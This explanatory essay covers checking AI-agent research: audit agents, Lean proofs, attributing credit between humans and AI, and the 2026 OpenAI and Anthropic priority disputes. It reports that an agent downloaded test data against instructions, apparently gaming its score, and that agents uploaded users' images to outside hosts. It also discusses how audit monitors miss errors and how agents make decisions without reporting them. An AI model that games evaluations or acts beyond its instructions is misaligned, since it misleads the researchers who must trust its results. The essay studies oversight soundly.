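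*DiscoveryAgent* then reports a test with eight people. The researchers generated a paper from an earlier stage of the autonomous protein project and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs. Each person had an hour to find problems. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent they could question.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
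|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

The study's two headline figures come from the last two rows. The claim that scientists found "14x" more errors compares the number of inserted errors found per person, 3.50 against 0.25. The "nine times" figure compares the share of reported problems that were inserted errors, 42.4 per cent against 4.8 per cent. A person could find more inserted errors by reporting more problems of the same quality, but this would not raise the share.

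Both ratios are fragile. An average of 0.25 among four people means that the group found one inserted error in total. If they had found two, "14x" would have become "7x". The comparison also varied the audit agent and the records together, so it does not separate their benefits. Someone with only the code might have been unable to find an error that misrepresented the logs. The reports that matched no inserted error may also describe real flaws in the paper, which the study did not count.

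The result for the group without an auditor probably matters more for accountability. Four reviewers each spent an hour with the paper and the complete code, which is more than most peer reviewers get, and found almost none of what the researchers had planted. A scientist who reads the draft and looks through the code before signing may do no better.

### A leak of test data

The auditors also found a serious error that nobody had planted. During the autonomous protein project, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data. The system had instructions to avoid such downloads. A predictor that uses the test answers will score well even if it is useless on new proteins, so a good score would have made the problem harder to suspect.

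Because every round had a saved state, the researchers could identify which round the download happened in. They restored the project to the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files and ran the later rounds again. The autonomous result compared with the steered run came from this repaired project. Without the saved states, they might have had to start again or withdraw the result. They also excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison because its run had retrieved the test's answers and scores from the internet.

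### Who checks the auditor

After the repair, the researchers used an audit agent to confirm that the system had not accessed the test data again. The agent may well be right, but a report that nothing is wrong is the hardest kind to check, because it gives a person nothing in particular to look at. When an auditor reports an error, it can point to the file, and a person can confirm the problem in a few minutes.

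*Beyond fabrication* reports no known study that has compared verdicts on agents' integrity, claim by claim, with the judgments of people who had not seen those verdicts. DiscoveryAgent's first experiment comes fairly close, because the researchers knew which claims were false, but they had made those claims false by having them contradict the records. An auditor could be excellent at catching such contradictions and still approve a study whose records faithfully describe a bad method. The *DiscoveryAgent* team acknowledges that its scores measure how well errors in the records are detected and do not establish that the science is correct.

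Adding a second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 per cent will get past both, but if they share blind spots, the full 10 per cent could. Sun and colleagues try to reduce this risk in their AGON system by giving each critic a fresh context and, where possible, a different model from the agent whose work it checks. This is a sensible precaution, although models from different companies may have picked up the same errors in training from similar data.

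People can also correct an auditor. In one session of the DiscoveryAgent study, a participant used evidence from a figure to challenge a numerical error the auditor had flagged. The auditor distinguished the two quantities and withdrew its objection, apparently correctly. But an auditor that gives way too easily would also withdraw a correct objection when a confident scientist pushed back.

A laboratory can test its own auditor by planting errors, as the researchers did. If it hides 20 errors in old reports and the auditor finds 18, the laboratory has a rough estimate of how often the auditor misses errors of that kind. The planted errors should include some mistakes of method, such as treating a sensor's zeros as faults, as well as altered numbers. Regular tests would give a signer some reason to trust the auditor when it finds no errors, and they would take far less work than auditing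 every project by hand.

### What a proof checked in Lean settles

Mathematicians can check proofs with a tool that requires much less trust. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Ding and colleagues call proof assistants such as Lean sound and deterministic, meaning that they accept only valid proofs and always give the same result for the same proof. An invalid argument that got past every reviewing agent in the AI co-mathematician would fail in Lean. The reader must still check that the file contains no extra assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, but Lean can list these.

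Someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. An agent might formalise it as the statement that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which (q − p)² is at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent, because the only other pair that close together is 2 and 3. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If q is 2 and p is any larger prime, then q − p is 0, and its square is at most 4. The statement can therefore be proved in a few lines, and the proof would be valid in Lean but establish nothing about twin primes.

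A specialist who knew about this rule would see the problem quickly. Research-level theorems are harder to check, because they can depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Still, reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a hundred pages of argument, and this is the main advantage of formal proof for the person who signs.

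Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new, so a person or an agent still has to search the literature. Few systems seem to do this in a way that others can inspect. Ding and colleagues found a reported method for checking novelty in only 38 per cent of the working systems they examined.

Checking a proof doesn't establish who came up with the idea. A Lean version of the AI co-mathematician's group theory proof could be identical whether Marc Lackenby or an agent filled the gap, so anyone deciding on credit would need the record of the conversation.

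### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim wrote them, and many came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

With this many manuscripts, formal proofs could save years of checking. If a specialist needed a week to referee each manuscript, all 722 would take one person nearly 14 years. If every manuscript had a Lean proof and it took a day to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, one person would need just under three years of working days. These times are only illustrative, and a difficult proof can occupy several referees for months. Many specialists could share the work, but only a few people may know enough about a given theorem to judge it, and they have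 their own research to do.

If even 2 per cent of the formal statements differed from the intended theorems, about 14 results would be misleading despite having valid proofs, and readers might check them less carefully because Lean had accepted them. The informal results need more caution. OpenAI's warning about them is honest, but a mathematician who wants to build on one of those theorems will have to referee it herself first.

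## Whether human and machine contributions can be told apart

Even when a result passes every check, readers may not be able to tell who thought of what. Suppose two biologists, Marta and Jonas, each have ten years of moth counts from gardens in the same city. Marta asks an agent what would be worth studying. It suggests, in 40 words, testing whether moth numbers changed after the council replaced the old street lamps with LEDs, an idea that had not occurred to her. She analyses the data herself and writes every sentence of a 4,000-word paper. Jonas thinks of the same question on his own and describes it to an agent in 40 words. The agent writes the code and a 4,000-word paper, which he checks and signs.

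A word count puts the agent's share at about 1 per cent for Marta's paper and 99 per cent for Jonas's. Lines of code give the same ranking, because Marta wrote all of her code and the agent wrote all of Jonas's. These counts are a fair measure of labour. But if the papers are worth reading mainly for their questions, the agent contributed more to Marta's paper, and both counts get the ranking backwards.

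Translation researchers have better measures of this kind. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) lists several, including how much a person changes a machine's draft and how much time and mental effort this takes. These measures suit translation because the original text determines what the translator has to say. They would not help with Marta's paper, since her agent never wrote a draft.

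### Tracing a goal through a conversation

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, describe CoTrace, a method that measures who shaped the goal of a project separately from who carried it out. They define a goal as a desired outcome, such as a paper about moths, together with its requirements. A requirement is a condition that somebody could check with a yes or no. Language models analyse the conversation in four stages:

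1. They identify the outcomes and split each message into small actions, such as asking or suggesting. They label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
2. They extract the requirements for each outcome and record which actions created, revised or deleted them. Advice does not count as a requirement unless somebody adopts it as binding.
3. They look back through earlier turns with similar content and judge whether each action influenced the requirement. Direct influence scores 4 or 5 and indirect influence 1 to 3. Actions in the turn that created the requirement score 5.
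4. They add up the scores for each party, keeping shaping and executing apart.

If I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, the contribution of party p to that requirement is

M(p, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over all of p's actions.

Marta's conversation might produce these scores for shaping the goal (the numbers are illustrative):

| Requirement | Marta | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether moth numbers changed after the council replaced the lamps | 5 | 3 |
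| Include streets that kept their old lamps | 2 | 5 |
| Leave out gardens with less than five years of counts | 5 | 0 |

The agent has 8 of the 20 points, or 40 per cent. Jonas stated all his requirements himself, so his agent would get no points for shaping and nearly all the points for executing. CoTrace therefore ranks the two cases correctly.

The individual scores are less convincing. Marta gets 5 points for accepting the question, while the agent gets 3 for thinking of it, because Kim and colleagues treat offering an option that someone else selects as indirect influence. Each requirement also carries the same weight, so leaving out a few gardens counts as much as choosing the question for the whole study. Adding weights would require someone to judge how important each requirement was.

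One of the researchers checked a sample of the method's output from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6 per cent of 181 goals, 92.2 per cent of 167 requirements and 95.1 per cent of 184 influence labels. Ten people reviewed analyses of their own conversations, and their average agreement with each part of the analysis was above 4 out of 5. When the team corrupted up to 30 per cent of the labels at random, the models' overall share of goal shaping changed by less than one percentage point.

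This is good evidence that scattered errors do little harm, but a consistent bias would be harder to detect. The manual check measured how many of the extracted items were valid, so it could not reveal contributions that CoTrace had missed. In six of the nine wrong influence labels, CoTrace identified the wrong party. In some of these, the user stated a broad goal and the model worked out the concrete requirements, but CoTrace gave the main credit to the user. If its mistakes usually favor the user, it understates the machine's contribution.

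### Decisions that users overlook

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the models accounted for 11 to 26 per cent of goal shaping and 96 to 99 per cent of execution. They rarely set the overall outcome, but contributed more to subgoals and more still to individual requirements. In data analysis, they created 47 per cent of the requirements. Many of these were details that users seldom mention, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness.

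Small requirements can determine a result. In the wheat study, the agent's rule for handling zeros determined what the student found, although he had chosen what to investigate.

To see whether people notice such decisions, the researchers asked ten students to work with a chatbot to plan a day out for their visiting parents. The students rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5 before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own part in executing the plan fell by an average of 1.8 points, and their ratings of the chatbot's part rose by 0.5. The survey listed "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of execution, so these ratings cover some real decisions. Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

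Some ratings of who had shaped the goal rose and others fell, and the average for the chatbot fell by 0.4. The study therefore suggests that people overestimate their part in the detailed choices, but not that they generally underestimate the chatbot's influence on their goals. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed the students. One student objected that CoTrace missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". The same objection could apply to Lenat's work with Eurisko, since he spent his mornings choosing which of its rules to keep.

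A more serious weakness for research agents is that CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states, and an agent can make a decision without stating it. Kim and colleagues analysed conversations with agents that could act without sending a message first, and found that the agents had created only 5.6 per cent of the requirements in data analysis. They conclude that these agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but that figure would not include unstated decisions.

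A simulation by the same team makes this explanation more plausible. Agents created 24.5 per cent of the requirements when they could use tools silently, and 42.9 per cent when they had to send a message before each use. Having to explain themselves may have led them to propose more, or to announce decisions they would otherwise have made silently. Agents seldom have to explain a step in a long autonomous run, so a low score there could mean that they made few decisions or that they left many unreported.

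### What people think deserves credit

A measure of influence is only useful for assigning credit if people agree that influence deserves it. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing something at work with a partner. For 77 of them the partner was an AI system, and for 78 it was a colleague. They chose how to share the authorship for different contributions, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale:

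- −3: the respondent is the sole author
- −2: the partner gets an acknowledgment
- −1: the partner is the second author
- 0: they are equal authors
- +1 to +3: the same steps in reverse, ending with the partner as sole author

| What the partner did | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Gave ideas or feedback when asked | −1.64 | −1.54 |
| Gave ideas or feedback unasked | −1.37 | −1.61 |
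| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the whole text unasked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

Credit depended on the type of contribution and the amount of text. Changes to content earned more credit than changes to form, such as grammar and style. Acting without being asked made a significant difference only for an AI system that wrote the whole text. The AI system usually got less credit than a colleague for the same work, although the gap for new ideas was small enough to be due to chance.

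By these standards, Marta's agent would deserve something between an acknowledgment and second authorship, and Jonas's would be the main author. The respondents' ranking would therefore be close to one based on word count. King, who wants credit to go to the source of the idea that caused a discovery, would reverse that ranking. But the survey was about office writing, and respondents may have assumed that a partner who wrote the whole text also supplied the ideas. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing edits to images, concludes from earlier research that people do not judge contributions by the amount of activity alone.

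People also do not always declare the credit they believe is due. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce four postcards each from New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one by GPT-3, picked one from three that GPT-3 had written, and were simply given the last. They then posted all four on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

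The less influence people had over a text, the less they felt that it belonged to them. Yet they often left the AI out of the author field even when they did not consider the text their own. A second study, with 96 people, found the same pattern and compared AI-generated texts with texts by a supposedly human ghostwriter. People gave similar reasons for leaving out the AI and the ghostwriter. According to He and colleagues, 61.5 per cent of participants in the second study thought people should have to declare AI involvement.

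Both studies were about postcards and took place before journals had rules about AI. But scientists have much stronger reasons than postcard writers not to credit a helper, because their careers can depend on what they publish. The results are a reason not to rely only on what authors declare, even when they know that the machine did the work.

People may not always know how much they and the AI each contributed. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) asked people who had done more of the creative thinking behind an idea, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 40 both when the model led the work in a single round and when the person led and the model made suggestions. Either changing who led had little effect on who did the creative thinking, or people did not notice the effect.

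### Logs of human intervention

A log made during the work does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty afterwards. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a system that spent several weeks studying copper–zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. It investigated how molecules on the surface of the metal affect whether zinc atoms rise to the surface or stay below it. People could not edit its files or steer it off the record. They could only send it guidance or approve and reject its proposals, and it logged each intervention as an event in one of seven categories:

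| Category | Logged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Setting the research objective |
| Domain clarification | 0 | |
| Local correction | 3 | Fixing a calculation that kept restarting |
| Goal steering | 2 | Adding the geometry of the surface to the main question |
| Method constraint | 1 | Setting a limit for rejecting distorted structures |
| Auditor escalation, including approvals | 9 | Choosing which research proposal to pursue |
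| Termination decision | 0 | |

The system made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times, or once every 855 calls. Like OpenAI's count of interventions, this ratio gives large and small decisions equal weight. One of the nine approvals selected the research proposal for the whole project, while another only accepted some calculations that had not fully converged. The count also excludes the expertise that people had built into the system's skills before it started.

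The descriptions in the log are much more useful than the total. They list the change to the main question as steering by a person, but elsewhere in the paper Fei and colleagues present the same change as the system revising its own goal in response to evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, for instance if the system proposed the change and a person decided on it. But a reader of only the second account would give the system all the credit.

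*CreditMap* tested how much detail such records need, using 250 questions about who had done what in a project. A full ledger led to the right answer for 94 per cent of the questions, records of roles alone for 68 per cent, CRediT roles for 18 per cent, and a statement of whether anyone had used AI for none. This is a strong argument for detailed logs, at least for questions about events that somebody recorded. The paper also reports that reviewers considered attribution fairer with the ledger, but the reviewers were language models.

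### What the log leaves out

Logs don't record every influence. If Marta mentions the street lamps to Jonas over coffee and he types the question into his agent the next morning, his log will record the idea as his instead of Marta's. It could also record the idea as his if he had read it a week earlier in a chat with another model, and he might sincerely believe it was his. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A log also wouldn't show whether the agent's suggestion to Marta came from a paper in its training data.

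Marta's log also leaves out options that the agent never offered, such as a question about pesticides that she might have preferred. She could rerun the agent twenty times from the same point to see what else it proposes. This would give her a rough idea of how much its first answer narrowed her choice, but it would not reveal questions that no run produced.

### Influence that belongs to both

Even a complete record would not always make it possible to separate human from machine contributions, because some depend on both. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had created. In 18 of them, the user was responding to something the model had provided, such as a draft or a plan. The user might never have thought of the requirement without the draft, even though the draft did not contain it.

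MatHarness's most important correction had the same structure. Its draft paper claimed that the geometry of the surface reversed the effect of formate, one of the molecules in the study. An auditor agent pointed out that the two surfaces being compared also differed in how densely formate covered them. A person approved moving computing time from another calculation to a fairer comparison, and that comparison overturned the claim. The correction may have depended on both the agent's objection and the person's approval.

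If credit means the difference that a party's absence would have made, the auditor and the person could each claim all of it, which adds up to 200 per cent. Game theory offers a rule that avoids this, called the Shapley value. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose a result is worth 1, and neither party could achieve any of it alone. Whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 1, so each gets

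½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

When both parties were indispensable, the rule splits credit evenly, whether one of them spent a minute on the project or a year. Lenat wrote that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. Taken literally, that makes the split 50/50, not 60/40. The calculation is sound, but the result depends on the decision to reward indispensability. Rewarding effort or originality would require a different rule, and the log cannot be used to determine which rule is right.

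### When people agree on the facts

People can also accept the same trace and disagree about what it means. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used a language model for an assignment. Both students had scored 100. After reading the logs, one assistant cut Student A's score to 0, and the other left it at 100. The assistants then used CoTrace, which they found quicker than reading the raw logs, and revised three of their four ratings of how much the students had relied on the model, but neither changed a score.

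The two assistants described broadly similar use, so they disagreed largely about how much help a student may have. Ye argues that a trace cannot show whether a contribution was legitimate or should reduce somebody's credit, because both depend on the norms of the setting. A university hiring Marta for her original ideas would want to know that the agent suggested the lamps, while the council deciding whether to replace the remaining lamps would mainly want to know whether her analysis was right.

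## Two disputes of 2026 over who found a result first

Marta can open her own log and see that an agent suggested the street lamps. It would be much harder for her to check whether an idea had gone the other way, from her conversations to a company's model. Two groups of scientists raised that possibility in September 2026. One had put drafts of unpublished mathematics into an OpenAI product, and the other says it had shared an unpublished finding in biology with Anthropic's Claude. Each company announced a closely related discovery by its own agents. Both companies deny using the scientists' work, and nobody has shown that they did. The companies hold most of the records that could settle this.

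### What each side proved in the Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity. Real water cannot reach infinite speed, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

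Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out motion, which makes a blowup harder to produce. The related Euler equations leave viscosity out. An outside force, such as the push of a propeller, makes a blowup easier, but the force has to be smooth too, or a mathematician could create the blowup by putting in an infinite push.

Clay's official statement of the problem, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows four answers, A to D. A and B are proofs that smooth flows always stay smooth. C and D are proofs that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

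| Claimed blowup | Viscosity | Outside force | Who claims it | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | No | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September |
| Unforced Euler | No | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes | Yes | None | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 20 November |

OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes result answers Clay's question as Fefferman wrote it, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. An unforced blowup is generally the stronger result, because zero counts as a smooth force. OpenAI's Euler result is therefore stronger than the one by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and their November claim would be stronger than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. However, Buckmaster and Alpöge have not yet released a file of numerical data for one of the main steps, so nobody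 can fully check the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Both sides drew heavily on work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method, which stacks infinitely many layers of flow. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force, but together the layers produce a blowup. However, combining them could make the total force rough. By 2023 the pair had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have found a way to keep the force smooth.

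### A year of work and a rumour

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge is one at Anthropic. In a statement released on 7 September, Buckmaster called their work a purely personal collaboration, with no official involvement by either employer. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and put all their drafts into Codex.

Progress was slow for most of a year. Then on 15 August they obtained blowups for the Euler equations and for the related Boussinesq model. Buckmaster describes the first proof Alpöge sent him, which a language model had written, as "the most horrendous I have ever read". They verified it in Lean on 22 August and began rewriting it so that people could read it.

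OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They set the new model to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups of agents. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

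Nearly 100 agents found the unforced Euler blowup in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took about 38 hours.

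OpenAI executives put the cost of the math solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Company representatives said at a news conference that Live Science covered that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

On 3 September, while the agents were still running, Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the rumours about Anthropic probably concerned his private work with Alpöge. He said that the two of them would publish soon, but did not say which problem they had solved. He received a reply the same day asking for details "to avoid competing" and offering him computing power.

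By OpenAI's own dates, the competition had already begun. The reply that Buckmaster quotes does not mention the competition, although its writer may not have known about it. OpenAI's post leaves out this exchange. According to the post, OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on 6 September, after the project was complete, because it believed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. That may be how the team saw it, but at least one person at OpenAI had a reason to connect the rumour with Buckmaster two days before the agents finished.

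### The calls of 6 September

Buckmaster spoke twice that Sunday with the mathematician he had written to and with Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort. Alpöge was not on the calls. Buckmaster says they told him that the model had received only the problem statement, and Bubeck had told Alpöge that there was "very little human input". Later in the conversation, Buckmaster learned that a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches, and that Codex had written the prompt they showed him.

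OpenAI's post later confirmed much of this. People decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved the agents to it and had ideas passed between the groups, though the agents may have found every step of the proof. This fits the general pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI, where people make most of the decisions about direction and agents carry out most of the work.

By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI made him two offers:

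1. He and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day.
2. After publishing the Euler result, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had resolved it.

He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and complained that it would all be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers. When he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result the way it proposed, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

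Bubeck gave his account on X on 8 September. He denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported him. The Next Web had not independently verified either side's account of the private conversations.

The two accounts of the authorship offer may conflict less than they seem to. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) quotes Bubeck as saying "it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work". The article treats the offer as being about the Euler paper, but Buckmaster's statement says the solo paper was about Navier–Stokes. Bubeck could therefore have kept Alpöge off a paper about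 OpenAI's proof without trying to take the Euler result away from him.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published three papers shortly before midnight on 7 September, alongside a statement by Buckmaster. The papers were on the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations and a model of fluid in porous material. Buckmaster apologised for their quality, calling the Euler paper "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for the rush. OpenAI announced its own results about 12 hours later and recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler.

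### What OpenAI said about the drafts in Codex

On the calls, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training.

In its 8 September post, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that they had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for the project, The Next Web reported.

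According to Hindustan Times, the company later conducted an internal investigation and ruled out that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex had influenced the model, even through training.

These statements are compatible. An agent opening a user's files during a project is different from a model having learned from those files earlier, and OpenAI may have needed time to check its training data. But the last statement is much stronger than the one before it, and outsiders cannot test it without OpenAI's records. As reported, it also refers only to Buckmaster's prompts, so it is less clear what it means for any prompts Alpöge sent.

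The dates leave open whether the model learned from the pair's drafts. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, nearly two weeks after the pair had their Euler proof, and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the project. The drafts were therefore early enough to be used in training, if OpenAI's rules allowed it and its systems worked that fast.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, summarises those rules as they stood in September. OpenAI could train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded content from business products and its programming interface by default. Whether it could train on the pair's content therefore depends on which kind of account they used and how they had set it. Buckmaster's statement mentions only that he paid for his group's tools from his research funds, including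 a large bill to OpenAI.

De-identification also protects a scientist less than it may seem to. It removes the link between a text and its author, which is useful for medical questions or family photographs, but a proof is just as valuable without the mathematician's name.

OpenAI does use some material of this kind. In a separate incident, its agents uploaded ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting services in 53 cases. The images came from accounts that let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the company said it had already unlinked the images from those accounts and run them through a privacy filter, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. The incident shows that users' material can end up in OpenAI's research systems, but it is not evidence that the Codex drafts did.

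### Claude and the enzyme system

Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. Its staff had written a prompt, and about 950 agents working from it for 21 hours found the pattern behind the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre then said he had shared the same unpublished finding with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude got the idea from his conversations. *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years.

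Anthropic reports that it did ten further runs, all of which missed the pattern. The Navier–Stokes dispute lacks evidence of this kind. If each run had the same chance x of finding the pattern, the probability of ten misses would be (1 − x)¹⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once x is above about 26 per cent. A comparable run would therefore probably find the pattern less than about a quarter of the time.

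The misses are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Claude had learned Mestre's finding thoroughly and would repeat it whenever the subject came up. They are much weaker evidence against a faint influence. A model might pick up a little from a few conversations and use it only occasionally, which would look much like a lucky independent discovery. The misses also make the achievement weaker evidence of what Claude can do reliably, because only the successful run became news.

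Mestre's claim to have been first does not depend on how Claude found the pattern. He could establish it with records showing that he had the finding earlier, even if the agents never used anything he typed.

### Four routes an idea could take

The agents could have reached each result by any of four routes, or by a combination of them.

| Route | What would help to show it | Who holds the evidence |
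|---|---|---|
| Direct access: staff or agents opened the scientists' files or conversations | Access logs and a list of everything the agents read | The company |
| Training: the model learned from the conversations | The training data and its dates; the user's account settings | The company; the user has the original conversations |
| Rumour: people heard about the work and told the agents where to look | Staff messages, and the text and dates of the prompts | The company, and whoever passed on the rumour |
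| Independent discovery: the agents worked it out from public sources | A full record of the agents' steps; repeat runs by a model that never had the disputed data | The company |

OpenAI says it started the Navier–Stokes effort partly because of a rumour, the only route that either company has confirmed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

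The rumour need not have contained any mathematics to be valuable. Suppose that an attempt costs $5 million and has a 1 per cent chance of success. A company would expect to spend $500 million for each problem it solved, and most would not try. If a rumour that somebody has succeeded with AI raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost falls to $25 million. (These numbers are only illustrative, and OpenAI also had a much better model than before.)

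It is unclear how detailed this rumour was. OpenAI mentions only that two Millennium problems had reportedly been solved. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI's early prompts would be good evidence. A prompt of 1 September that suggested stacking layers of flow would point to a detailed leak, while one that listed Clay's four answers would not. OpenAI says it offered the pair access to all the prompts it used, so some of this evidence could be fairly easy to share.

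Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard the word "forced", because almost nobody else he knew was working on that route and he did not think a model would reach it in a few days from the problem statement. The word alone is fairly weak evidence, because answers C and D both allow a force and OpenAI says it assigned them to separate groups. The similar method is stronger evidence, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published on it for years, and the agents could read a copy of the internet.

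Much therefore depends on how likely the agents were to choose this method on their own. Suppose someone initially puts the probability that the pair's work reached the model at 5 per cent, and assumes that the agents would certainly have used the same method if it had. If the agents had a 50 per cent chance of using the method anyway, the match raises that probability only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10 per cent. If they had a 5 per cent chance, the probability rises to 51 per cent. Specialists who know the literature could estimate the agents' chance of choosing the method better than either company's press office could, especially if they could read the agents' messages.

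Two other facts favour independent discovery. OpenAI's agents proved an unforced Euler blowup, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done, and OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. The model also turned out to be very capable. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts in October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. A system that can do this would not have needed stolen drafts to make progress on Navier–Stokes. But it could still have used them, and the October results cannot show what happened in September.

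Direct access should be the easiest route to investigate, because computer systems can log who opens which file. An outside examiner could inspect those logs without publishing anybody's data. The examiner would also need to check the agents' stored copy of the internet, in case it contained a leaked draft.

The effect of training is much harder to test by experiment. In principle, a company could train a second model without the disputed conversations and see whether it still makes the discovery. But if the discovery is rare, the test would take many runs. If the original enzyme run and the ten misses are comparable, Claude succeeded once in 11 tries. At that rate, even an identical model would need 32 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. For Navier–Stokes, each run could cost millions of dollars.

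Records could more easily rule out training as the source. If Mestre shared his finding after Anthropic had fixed the model's training data, the model could not have learned it in training. The same would be true if a scientist had opted out and the company had respected the choice. If the dates and settings don't rule this out, an examiner could search the training data for the scientist's text, although a search might miss a paraphrase or a summary.

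### Who deserved to be an author

The offer to Buckmaster is hard to defend on grounds of contribution. If OpenAI's account is right, neither he nor Alpöge contributed directly to its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster had not seen the proof, so he was in a poor position to answer for it as an author. If the pair's work did reach the model, both had a claim to credit. It doesn't make sense in either case to name Buckmaster and leave out Alpöge.

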